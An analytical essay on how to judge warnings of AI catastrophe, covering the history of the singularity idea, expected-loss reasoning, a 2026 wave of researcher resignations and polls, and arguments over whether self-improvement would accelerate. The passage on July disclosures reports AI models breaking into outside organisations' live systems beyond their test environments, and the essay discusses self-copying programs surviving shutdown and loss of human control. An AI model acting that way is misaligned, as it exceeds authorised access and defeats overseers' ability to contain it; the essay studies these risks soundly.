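# Fear-mongering or serious risk? How to judge unlikely technological catastrophes, with the singularity as the test case

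## The singularity, speculative risk and the charge of fear-mongering

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which self-improving machines push technological change beyond human control and prediction. Some people who expect it hope it will cure disease and end poverty. Others warn it could kill everyone, and their critics often accuse them of fear-mongering. No singularity has happened before, so the danger can't be judged in the usual way, by counting past cases.

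### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Most versions of the idea go back to a few sentences that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good asked readers to suppose an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers explained the key step in *The Singularity* (2010). A machine better than people at design can design something better than anything people can design. If people designed the first machine, it can therefore design one better than itself. The eventual result is now usually called superintelligence, meaning a machine far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

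Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers ends the quotation just before this condition. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone include it in their history of research on existential dangers from AI, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023), and read it as a hint of the risk.

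Good was not an alarmist, though. He opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he had predicted giant strides in medicine every month, along with overpopulation (because disease would vanish) and unemployment (because robots would be so efficient). He wanted a single machine under United Nations control, since several might come into conflict. He guessed that all this would arrive in 1978 but said he might be wrong.

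The word "singularity" has a separate history. In 1958, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which his fellow mathematician John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary but very fast progress. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later attached the word to minds greater than human. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come through artificial intelligence, but also that large computer networks might "wake up", people might join themselves closely to computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible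 result, and perhaps not the most frightening. If he was wrong, he wrote, hardware would stop improving because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, and runaway growth in intelligence would never start.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same premise. According to Kahn (2026) in *Welcome to the singularity*, Kurzweil predicted in his 2005 bestseller that people would merge with the machines through nanotechnology and brain-computer links, and so escape the limits of the body. Kurzweil set the date at 2045. Burden and colleagues recount that the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or beyond it. Rees compared belief in the singularity with belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to carry the faithful up to heaven.

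The word has since spread over several meanings, which Chalmers sorts by strictness. In the loose sense it covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the core sense it means Good's explosion. In the strictest sense speed and intelligence become infinite, and a simple sum shows how anyone could arrive at that idea. Suppose that computer speed doubles every two years, and that machines then take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

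2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers concedes that physics rules out infinitely many, but a steep climb to the physical limits, whatever they are, remains possible, and he sees little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near them.

These differences matter because several technology leaders announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun. The founders of the payments company Stripe dated it to 1 January. The evidence Kahn reports from Stripe is commercial: incorporations through one of its services more than doubled, and new sign-ups rose by 50% in a year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity was here. He meant above all that machines had begun to speed up science as a whole, bringing "great wealth and potentially great peril" (Clark, 2026,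 *Import AI 477*). When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar announcement in July, Shivam wrote in *AI singularity explained* that it was a claim about a word and not really about a new capability. Even if everything Stripe and Clark report is true, it does not show whether machines are now designing their successors without human direction, as in Good's loop.

### Three claims that travel together

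People who warn about the singularity usually make three claims: that an intelligence explosion will happen, that it would end in catastrophe, and that people should act now. Someone can easily accept one of these without the others. Kurzweil accepts something like the first and rejects the second. Good accepted the first but concluded that people should hurry to bring it about, which is the opposite of the usual advice. Vinge thought the first likely and the second possible, but had little faith in prohibition. He argued that economic and military competition would carry the research forward even if every government were afraid of it, but that people could still choose the starting conditions with some care.

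Chalmers deliberately keeps the three claims apart. He argues for the first at length, with the reservation that a disaster or a deliberate ban might intervene. He leaves the second open, but still takes up the third because he thinks an event of this size deserves thought even if it is unlikely. So doubt about the first claim does not by itself dispose of the third, and a proof of the first would not establish the second. For example, it does not follow that we are doomed if machines will soon improve themselves, or that there is nothing to do if the doomsday story is far-fetched.

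### What the charge of fear-mongering means

It is more useful to define fear-mongering as spreading alarm beyond what the speaker's evidence supports than to define it by motive. Readers can test that charge by comparing the speaker's claims with the evidence the speaker had. Dictionaries define the term by motive. Oxford Learner's Dictionaries' entry for *fearmongering* describes it as deliberately spreading stories to frighten people, and Dictionary.com's entry adds the aim of manipulating them. But outsiders can rarely see a speaker's motive, and a bad motive does not make the danger any smaller.

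An exchange from October 2025 shows why the definition matters. Clark had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", answered that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture here means bending an industry's rules to suit one's own company. Sacks was talking about why Clark spoke. Whether or not he was right about Anthropic's strategy, his remark doesn't settle whether Clark's fears had good grounds.

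Sincerity proves just as little, because a sincere warning can rest on an argument with a flaw that the speaker has not noticed. According to Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, many people in Silicon Valley earnestly believe that AI could harm humanity, and some of those who speak out stand to gain careers and book deals from it. Those gains do not make their warnings false. Exaggeration does not make a danger unreal either. A campaigner who announces a 90% chance of disaster on evidence that supports 5% is fear-mongering, but a 5% chance of that disaster would still be dreadful.

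### Probability, severity and expected loss

A singularity catastrophe is a speculative risk, meaning a possible harm for which the case rests mainly on reasoning, because nothing like it has happened. (In insurance, the term means a gamble that may end in gain as well as loss.) Calling a risk speculative describes the kind of evidence for it without judging that evidence. Burden and colleagues call the early writing on machine intelligence extremely speculative, but also credit it with setting the stage for a field of research. They quote the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his views on thinking machines. Turing thought conjectures were useful, and harmless as long as the writer clearly distinguished them from proved facts.

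When there is no record of past cases, a probability given for such a risk is a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief in a claim. In 2010, Chalmers put his credence that human-level AI would exist before 2100 at somewhere over one-half, though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. Big Technology objects to such numbers when they concern human extinction, calling the risk "completely unquantifiable" and the percentages guesswork that only looks like mathematics. The objection is partly right, because a credence is not a measurement and the figure adds nothing to the reasons behind it. But anyone who decides to build or ban a machine is judging the danger small enough or large enough to justify the decision, and stating a number lets other people see that judgement and argue with it.

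Severity is how bad the outcome would be if it happened, including whether recovery is possible. At the far end of the scale lies existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Expected loss combines the two quantities:

expected loss = probability × severity

Take one danger that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1 million people, and another that will certainly kill 1,000.

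0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths

1 × 1,000 = 1,000 deaths

A one-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as a certain thousand deaths, so a planner who cared only about expected loss would pay the same to remove either danger. Reasonable people may still treat them differently. One reason to favor removing the certain danger is that doing so is sure to save a thousand lives, whereas money spent on the unlikely one will, 999 times in 1,000, turn out to have saved nobody. One reason to favor removing the unlikely danger is that a million deaths at once could wreck the hospitals and governments that survivors need to recover, and a count of deaths leaves that damage out.

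The comparison also depends on how far the probability estimate can be trusted. If the true chance of the first danger is 1 in 100, its expected loss is 10,000 deaths; if it is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is 10. The thousand certain deaths involve no such uncertainty. Repetition also matters, because a country that faced the 1 in 1,000 danger anew every year would have only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand years unharmed.

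### Two ways of being wrong

Someone who believes a warning may be raising a false alarm, and someone who dismisses it may be giving false reassurance about a real danger.

False alarms do harm beyond the money spent on precautions. If machines could bring the monthly medical advances Good imagined, people would die because of every month of needless delay. Rules that legislators write out of fear may protect the biggest companies from competition, which is close to what Sacks alleged. The public may also take the next warning less seriously, and that warning could be correct.

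People who are falsely reassured suffer the harm and lose the time in which somebody could have prevented it. After most disasters, the survivors can find out what went wrong and do better. Extinction leaves nobody to learn from it, so false reassurance about an existential danger is usually a worse mistake than a false alarm. But this depends on what the alarm would stop. If Good was right in 1965 that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, a false alarm that halted the work could also be fatal.

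A government that acts on weaker evidence will miss fewer real dangers but chase more unreal ones, and a government that demands stronger evidence will do the reverse. Reducing both errors takes better evidence. Hindsight is also a poor way to judge warnings. Suppose ten people warn of ten separate disasters, each with a true probability of 10%. On average, nine of the disasters will never happen, and the nine people who warned of them will look foolish even though they weren't mistaken.

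### The order of judgement

People disagree about how likely self-improving machines are to cause a catastrophe. Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from near zero to near certainty. ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax"* reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the figure at more than 10%, and President Trump replied that the whole thing was a hoax. A sound way of judging the warning has to work whether catastrophe is very unlikely or almost certain, so deciding how much an unlikely danger should count is not enough.

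The first step is to separate the alarm from the evidence, since the number of frightened people and the strength of their fear don't show how likely a catastrophe is. The next is to state the claim exactly, which for the singularity means breaking a long story into parts that someone could check. The claim is then definite enough to be given a probability. If the calculated probability is small, the next step is to ask how likely the calculation itself is to be wrong. The result can then be compared with the record of past warnings about technology, from particle colliders to the space shuttle.

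After estimating the probability of the harm, the judge has to weigh it against the harm's severity and the drawbacks of acting, and decide whether a tiny chance of an enormous loss may outweigh everything else. The last step is to choose a response that allows for the possibility that people will never agree on the probabilities.

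## What public alarm does and does not show

The fear that AI might kill everyone became a front-page political issue in the United States in September 2026, after a young researcher's resignation post drew more than 150 million views. Alarm on that scale could mean that new evidence of danger had come out, or only that a more striking speaker had presented the old evidence.

### The episode in order

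Most of the evidence was public before the alarm began. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three versions of its Claude model had broken into three other organisations after a configuration error gave them internet access. In August, OpenAI could no longer rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, would reach the "Critical" level on its own scale of dangerous capabilities. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) gives these disclosures as background to the researcher's resignation. They are good evidence that models can hack real targets and that the companies' test environments don't reliably contain them. They don't show a model redesigning itself without human help,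 or trying to harm people for its own ends.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but carried on because they expected their rivals to behave worse.

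Much of the thread interpreted events that outsiders already knew about. As an insider, Coxon could add that executives and senior researchers who sounded measured in the press told him privately that they were afraid. His account is evidence of what those people believe, and only indirectly of what machines will do. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told Axios that in his four months at Anthropic he had not seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor. He was worried about the corners a company would cut as the pressure grew.

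Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes his admission that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The admission is better evidence than the number, because Hubinger is in a position to know whether Anthropic has a plan, and a company does not usually gain by telling customers that it lacks one. The 10% was his personal estimate, not an official Anthropic one. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reported that he later added that the risk from existing models was low, so his figure concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

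On the same day, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that made modern AI possible, about Hubinger's figure. Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and 1% a very foolish one, but said that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. The presenter replied, "Wow... oh my God," according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. Yet Hinton had already told BBC radio in December 2024 that the chance of catastrophe was 10% to 20%, according to Eleftheros Typos' *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

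Hinton's timescale has changed more than his probability. He once thought in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or fewer, according to Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026). A shorter timescale raises the yearly risk even if the overall probability stays the same. A 10% chance spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, but over 10 years it is about 1% a year.

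Politicians and the heads of AI companies then took positions, but these were not evidence about how likely a catastrophe was. The Los Angeles Times' *'It's going to be fine'* (2026) reports that Trump told a reporter things would be fine because "a little gear" would always be there to stop the machines, but Coxon had pointed out that a program that has copied itself to other computers survives when somebody unplugs the first one. The Straits Times' *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) reports that on 13 September he blamed such forces for raising things that would not happen. A day later he wrote of a "sick conspiracy". Meanwhile, the Frontier Act, a bill to put independent auditors inside AI companies and create a federal "kill switch", had drawn support from both the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the Republican representative Anna Paulina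 Luna. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace of development.

Another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, announced on 11 September that he had also resigned. He said a company could undergo an intelligence explosion without outsiders knowing. If he is right, a lack of public evidence is only weak evidence of safety, though it is not evidence of danger either. Someone who had followed the July disclosures closely would have had some reason to revise their estimate in September, mainly because of Hubinger's admission, but much less reason than a reader of the headlines might think.

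### What the polls measured

Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, while the story was still running, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. These add up to the 63% in the headlines. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". That wording groups people who expect the end of the world with people who see a moderate risk of it. "Moderate" also has no agreed size, so one person may mean 1% and another 30%.

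In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

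A CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, found the same order of fears (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely. So a large part of the public's fear concerns criminals and hostile governments, who could use AI to do harm without a singularity.

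The fear also predated the episode. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The two answers expressing the most concern were chosen by 19% and 27%. When YouGov repeated the question with 1,989 adults that November, the figures were 18% and 25%.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. If people were responding only to better evidence, concern should have changed in both groups, since both could read about the same hacks. The gap suggests that many people take their level of alarm partly from politicians and commentators they trust, but it does not show which group is closer to the truth.

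Even poll answers about likelihood vary widely with the question. Android Central reported a poll from the autumn of 2025 in which 53% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. When the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, only 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely. The two polls differed in wording and in whom they asked, and the real danger is unlikely to have halved between them.

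How concerned people are about a threat doesn't show how probable they think it is, because concern also depends on how bad the outcome would be, how soon it might come and whether anything can be done. A parent may be very concerned about a 1% chance that a child's fever is meningitis. Someone else may put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% and feel little concern, because it seems far off or because nothing can be done. An earlier YouGov poll measured both concern and perceived likelihood, and the threats ranked differently on each. It also shows how loosely people use the word "likely". In the poll, 70% of Americans said nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 62% said the same of an act of God, and a quarter said the same of an alien invasion. At least 32% must therefore have called both nuclear weapons and an act of God likely. If they meant that each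 had a better than even chance of wiping out humanity, the two probabilities would add up to more than 100%, which is impossible because humanity can be wiped out only once.

### The case against the alarm

Critics of the doom warnings have a stronger case than the President's. *Nature* set out an influential version in an editorial of June 2023, and the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, republished part of it. *Nature* argued that the picture of AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to own it. That brings in investment and weakens the case for regulating the companies. It also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists decide who counts as an expert. (The philosopher Huw Price later faulted the journal for ignoring the cost of being wrong.)

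Philip Ball made a newer version of this argument in Prospect after the September episode. Ball wrote that Coxon and Hubinger had said nothing new, since Nick Bostrom had made the case in *Superintelligence* in 2014 and others had repeated it. Journalists had hardly questioned where the claims came from, Ball argued, because the industry had spent years teaching the public to see its founders as geniuses whose creations ordinary people cannot understand. In Ball's view, people who promise paradise and people who predict extinction are both advertising the technology's power. The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx compared the scenario to a science fiction film and also doubted that the industry could be trusted to predict where its own products were heading.

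If fear-mongering means raising more alarm than the evidence supports, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) come closest to testing the charge, because they examined the arguments themselves. They searched two large databases of academic literature and analysed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found bold claims that often lacked support, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points, and little attention to the companies and infrastructure on which any such future would depend. This is a serious criticism of those papers, but it doesn't refute the best argument for a danger. The search also dates from September 2024, so it missed the hacks of July 2026, and it left out the books, blogs and company reports in which much of the debate takes place.

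### Does talk of doom distract from present harms?

Ball quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warning that building rules around "a future fantasy" would mean losing sight of where the real power lies. This warning rests on the claim that thinking about extinction makes people care less about biased software, disinformation or lost jobs. Experiments can test that claim, unlike the chance of a catastrophe.

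In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how much the groups worried about each kind of risk.

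The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more. Quinnipiac's results fit this pattern. After three weeks of news about extinction, more Americans still feared misuse by people than feared autonomous machines.

The experiments are evidence against the distraction claim where ordinary readers are concerned. They are weaker evidence about research budgets or legislatures, where time given to one bill is unavailable for others. Bareis and colleagues cite critics who believe that bills such as California's SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic harm from future models, diverted American policy from present problems. That could be true even if no voter's worries changed. Testing it would require studying what lawmakers and funders dropped to make room for work on catastrophic risks.

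### What a motive can prove

Bare testimony is a claim that listeners believe because of who makes it. Its weight depends on how much likelier the speaker would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a listener puts the chance of some danger at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. An insider then gives a warning. If the danger were real, the insider would have warned with a probability of 80%, and if it were unreal, with a probability of 20%. The warning is therefore four times likelier in the dangerous case, and the odds become 4 to 19:

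4 ÷ (4 + 19) ≈ 17%

Now suppose that the insider earns money from frightening people and would have given the warning with a probability of 80% whether or not the danger was real. The warning is then not evidence for or against the danger, so the listener should neither raise nor lower the 5% estimate.

By the same arithmetic, a listener should not multiply the odds by four again for Hubinger and again for Hinton. They draw on much of the same research, and *Newsnight* had asked Hinton about Hubinger's own figure. Agreement among several people is much weaker evidence when it comes from reading the same material than when each person reached the answer separately.

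Arguments are different, because a listener can check the steps without trusting the speaker. Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines is equally strong or weak whether it comes from a retired statistician or a company with shares to sell. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) accuses the AI industry of a culture of overpromising, but also makes objections that do not depend on anyone's motives. Grba objects that Bostrom treats superintelligence as obviously possible without explaining how it would emerge, and that software built to optimise a fixed goal has no evident reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. Either objection may fail, but finding out requires examining the machines and the reasoning.

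Commercial interest explains some warnings better than others. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gained nothing from a higher valuation. The executives' motives are less clear. Trump asked why company leaders would request rules that might hurt their own businesses. They may mean what they say, or they may expect the rules to hurt smaller rivals more. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought the leaders sincerely believed their warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

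Readers should be equally sceptical of firms that profit from reassurance. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that fears about AI were too strong. The Indian Express' *'A sick conspiracy'* (2026) reported that share prices fell on 14 September on news that AI growth might slow, because companies that make chips and build data centres could lose business. Huang may be right, but his word alone on this subject should carry no more weight than that of an executive who profits when people are in awe of AI.

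### Fear and probability

Even in honest, well-informed people, fear corresponds poorly to probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect in a 2002 article of that name. When an outcome stirs strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. Sunstein asked law students what they would pay to remove a small risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. On average, they offered only about twice as much when the risk was ten times larger.

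Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee had found a starker effect in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a penalty, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. For some the penalty was the loss of $20, and for others a painful but harmless electric shock. These were the median answers:

| Penalty | 1% chance | 99% chance |
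|---|---:|---:|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

As the chance went from 1% to 99%, the price of avoiding the loss rose eighteenfold, while the price of avoiding the shock rose by less than half. Once people pictured the shock, they hardly cared whether it was very unlikely or nearly certain.

These payments were imaginary and the stakes were small, and people may respond differently to the prospect of extinction. Still, the *Newsnight* presenter would probably not have been much calmer if Hinton had said 3%. Public fear is therefore a poor guide to whether the probability of a disaster is 10% or 0.1%. Probability neglect can also lead to too little alarm. People who are already as frightened as they can be at 1% won't react when better evidence raises the figure to 20%, and people to whom the danger feels like science fiction may ignore it at any probability. Jain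 (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes something similar in The Argument's poll, where a quarter of voters thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction but left it out of their two most important issues.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran, describes how fear also spreads from person to person. People tend to judge a danger by how easily examples of it come to mind. One vivid statement makes the danger easier to recall, so more people mention it, and each mention makes it easier still to recall. Some people take the repetition as evidence. Others join in because expressing doubt would make them look callous or foolish. In September 2026 a post led to television interviews, which led to questions for the President, then polls, then headlines about the polls, though the underlying facts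 had barely changed since the summer.

A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and earlier scares include both. It can also spread reassurance. Supporters who hear a president call a danger a hoax may repeat the word for the same social reasons that others repeat "10%". In either case, it helps to trace the claims to their sources and count how many people had their own evidence.

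### Three questions to put to a warning

A listener with no time to study AI can still ask anyone who gives a warning how exactly the harm would come about, how likely they think it is and why, and what would change their mind.

Coxon described parts of a mechanism, including systems that can hack anything and copies that survive a shutdown, but his thread included no probability. He did name one thing that was missing, a rigorous understanding of the minds the companies were about to train, and real progress on that ought to reassure him. Hubinger gave a number, but his widely quoted sentence included no reasons for preferring it to 2% or 40%. His remark about the missing plan suggests that having one would lower his estimate. Hinton mentioned cyberattacks, engineered viruses and the manipulation of people through conversation, and said he distrusted his own percentage.

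Someone who dismisses a risk has to answer the same questions as someone who warns of it. With his "little gear", Trump began to describe a mechanism, but he did not explain how it would work against a program with copies elsewhere, how likely it was to fail, or what evidence would worry him.

A speaker who answers poorly has not supplied the grounds for a claim, but those grounds may still exist. Coxon's whole thread was only seven posts long. A better way to find out whether the danger is real is to apply the questions to the longest and most careful version of the argument behind the thread.

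## Breaking the singularity scenario into claims that can be checked

Nobody can check the claim "the singularity will destroy us" until the speaker says what "destroy" means, by when it will happen and under what conditions.

"Destroy" could mean that everyone dies, that machines permanently take power from the survivors, or that civilisation collapses and later recovers, so two people who both say "10%" may have different disasters in mind. A prediction also needs a date, because without one it can never be proved wrong. It needs conditions too, because most serious warnings depend on what people do next. The best-known recent warning is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) state the condition more fully in *The Problem*, an introduction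 that Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write. They expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding or methods, and they think a sufficiently aggressive policy could prevent it.

Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 95% if anyone builds superintelligence, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that anyone will build it by 2040. The overall chance of extinction from superintelligence built by 2040 is then 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%. A newspaper could accurately report either 95% or 19% as this person's estimate.

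In one ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025, a superintelligent AI secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030 and then triggers them with a chemical spray. The psychologist Steven Pinker opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) with this passage as an example of the forecasts he doubts. The story has an outcome, a date and a mechanism, and each added detail makes it less probable. An AI is more likely to kill everyone by 2030 by some means than to do it in 2030 with a spray, so finding the spray absurd is not a reason to reject the broader claim.

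A more useful version would be: "By the end of 2070, AI systems that people cannot control will have killed nearly everyone or permanently taken away humanity's power over its future, unless governments stop companies from building more capable systems." For this to happen through a singularity, machines must match human AI researchers, their work must make AI progress faster and faster, people must lose control of the resulting systems, and that loss of control must end in catastrophe. Evidence for one step may not be evidence for the next.

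### Can machines do AI research?

Although Good imagined a machine that surpasses everyone at everything, the loop needs only machines that are as good as people at improving AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress towards this with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. On METR's tasks, which largely involve software, the horizon has been doubling within months. The journalist Jesse Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that a large and growing share of programmers now supervise AI agents instead of writing programs themselves.

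This is strong evidence that machines can do much of the daily work of an AI laboratory. But a model still fails half of the tasks as long as its time horizon, and those tasks have answers a tester can check. A researcher also has to decide which idea is worth months of work.

Time horizons mainly measure how well machines carry out a research plan, which is a different skill from thinking of a good one. The first step is therefore only partly complete. If machines become as good at choosing ideas as they are at carrying them out, the remaining steps could follow quickly, but progress on longer tasks alone doesn't show that machines will become that good at choosing ideas.

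### Does the loop speed up?

Chalmers's 2010 argument has three premises. The first is that there will be human-level AI. The second is that, if so, there will be AI that surpasses the best humans. The third is that, if that happens, there will be AI as far beyond the best human as the best human is beyond a mouse. This last premise describes the intelligence explosion, and Chalmers bases it on his proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

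If every machine can design a successor 10% better than itself, the 25th generation will be more than ten times as good as the original designers. If the improvement instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine will ever be more than 22% better than those designers. Both series begin with the same 10% step, so seeing one machine improve on its designers is not enough to tell them apart.

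Thorstad (2022) makes a similar complaint in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Chalmers supported the thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer with only somewhat greater design ability than the average person, who designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so intelligence and design ability don't simply rise together.

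Thorstad also gives reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If nine-tenths of a job becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job is only ten times faster. Finally, chips face physical and financial limits, because they overheat, the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms wide, and new factories cost billions of dollars.

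A simple model shows how these forces combine. Suppose that the first doubling of AI ability takes a year. Afterwards the machines do research *s* times as fast, but the next doubling takes *h* times as much work because the easy ideas have gone. If the same thing happens at every doubling, then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × *h* ÷ *s*

Growth accelerates if *h* is smaller than *s*, and slows if *h* is larger. The table keeps *s* at 2 and changes only *h*.

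| Extra work (*h*) | First four doublings, in months | Time until ability has grown a thousandfold |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | 3.8 years |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 3 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | 113 years |

Thorstad's best historical example fits this model, and it is less discouraging for an explosion than it first appears. Engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because research effort rose eighteenfold. Over some 21 doublings, each one took on average about 14% more work than the one before, so *h* was about 1.14. Thorstad is right that even a small rate of decline becomes large over many cycles, but the machines' gains in speed also accumulate. If each doubling made research 20% faster, the next would take less time despite requiring more work.

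However, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. If AI ability doubled only once for every ten doublings of hardware, each doubling of ability would take nearly four times as much work as the last. The loop would then fade unless research also became nearly four times as fast with each doubling. The dispute is therefore largely about how much harder each doubling gets and how much it speeds up research, and nobody has measured either well.

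In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom modeled the rate of AI improvement as the effort put into it divided by its difficulty. He assumed that the difficulty falls as the machine becomes more capable. In the resulting model, the machine's ability doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. Bostrom justified the falling difficulty by supposing that computers had long been doubling in capacity while the effort stayed roughly constant. Thorstad objects that the effort had grown enormously, which suggests that the difficulty was rising.

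Thorstad argues that intelligence lags behind hardware, citing research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and other tasks. The chess example is weaker than it looks, because every extra 400 points on the Elo rating scale multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad also challenged believers in the singularity to name a plausible measure of intelligence that does grow exponentially. METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, is now a reasonable candidate, though a machine that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as intelligent.

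METR's trend does not show whether the loop has begun, because AI companies have been buying more chips and spending more on research while the horizon has grown. Those increases could produce rapid doublings even if *h* were larger than *s*. A better test would hold chips and human staff constant and check whether progress still sped up as AI did more of the research.

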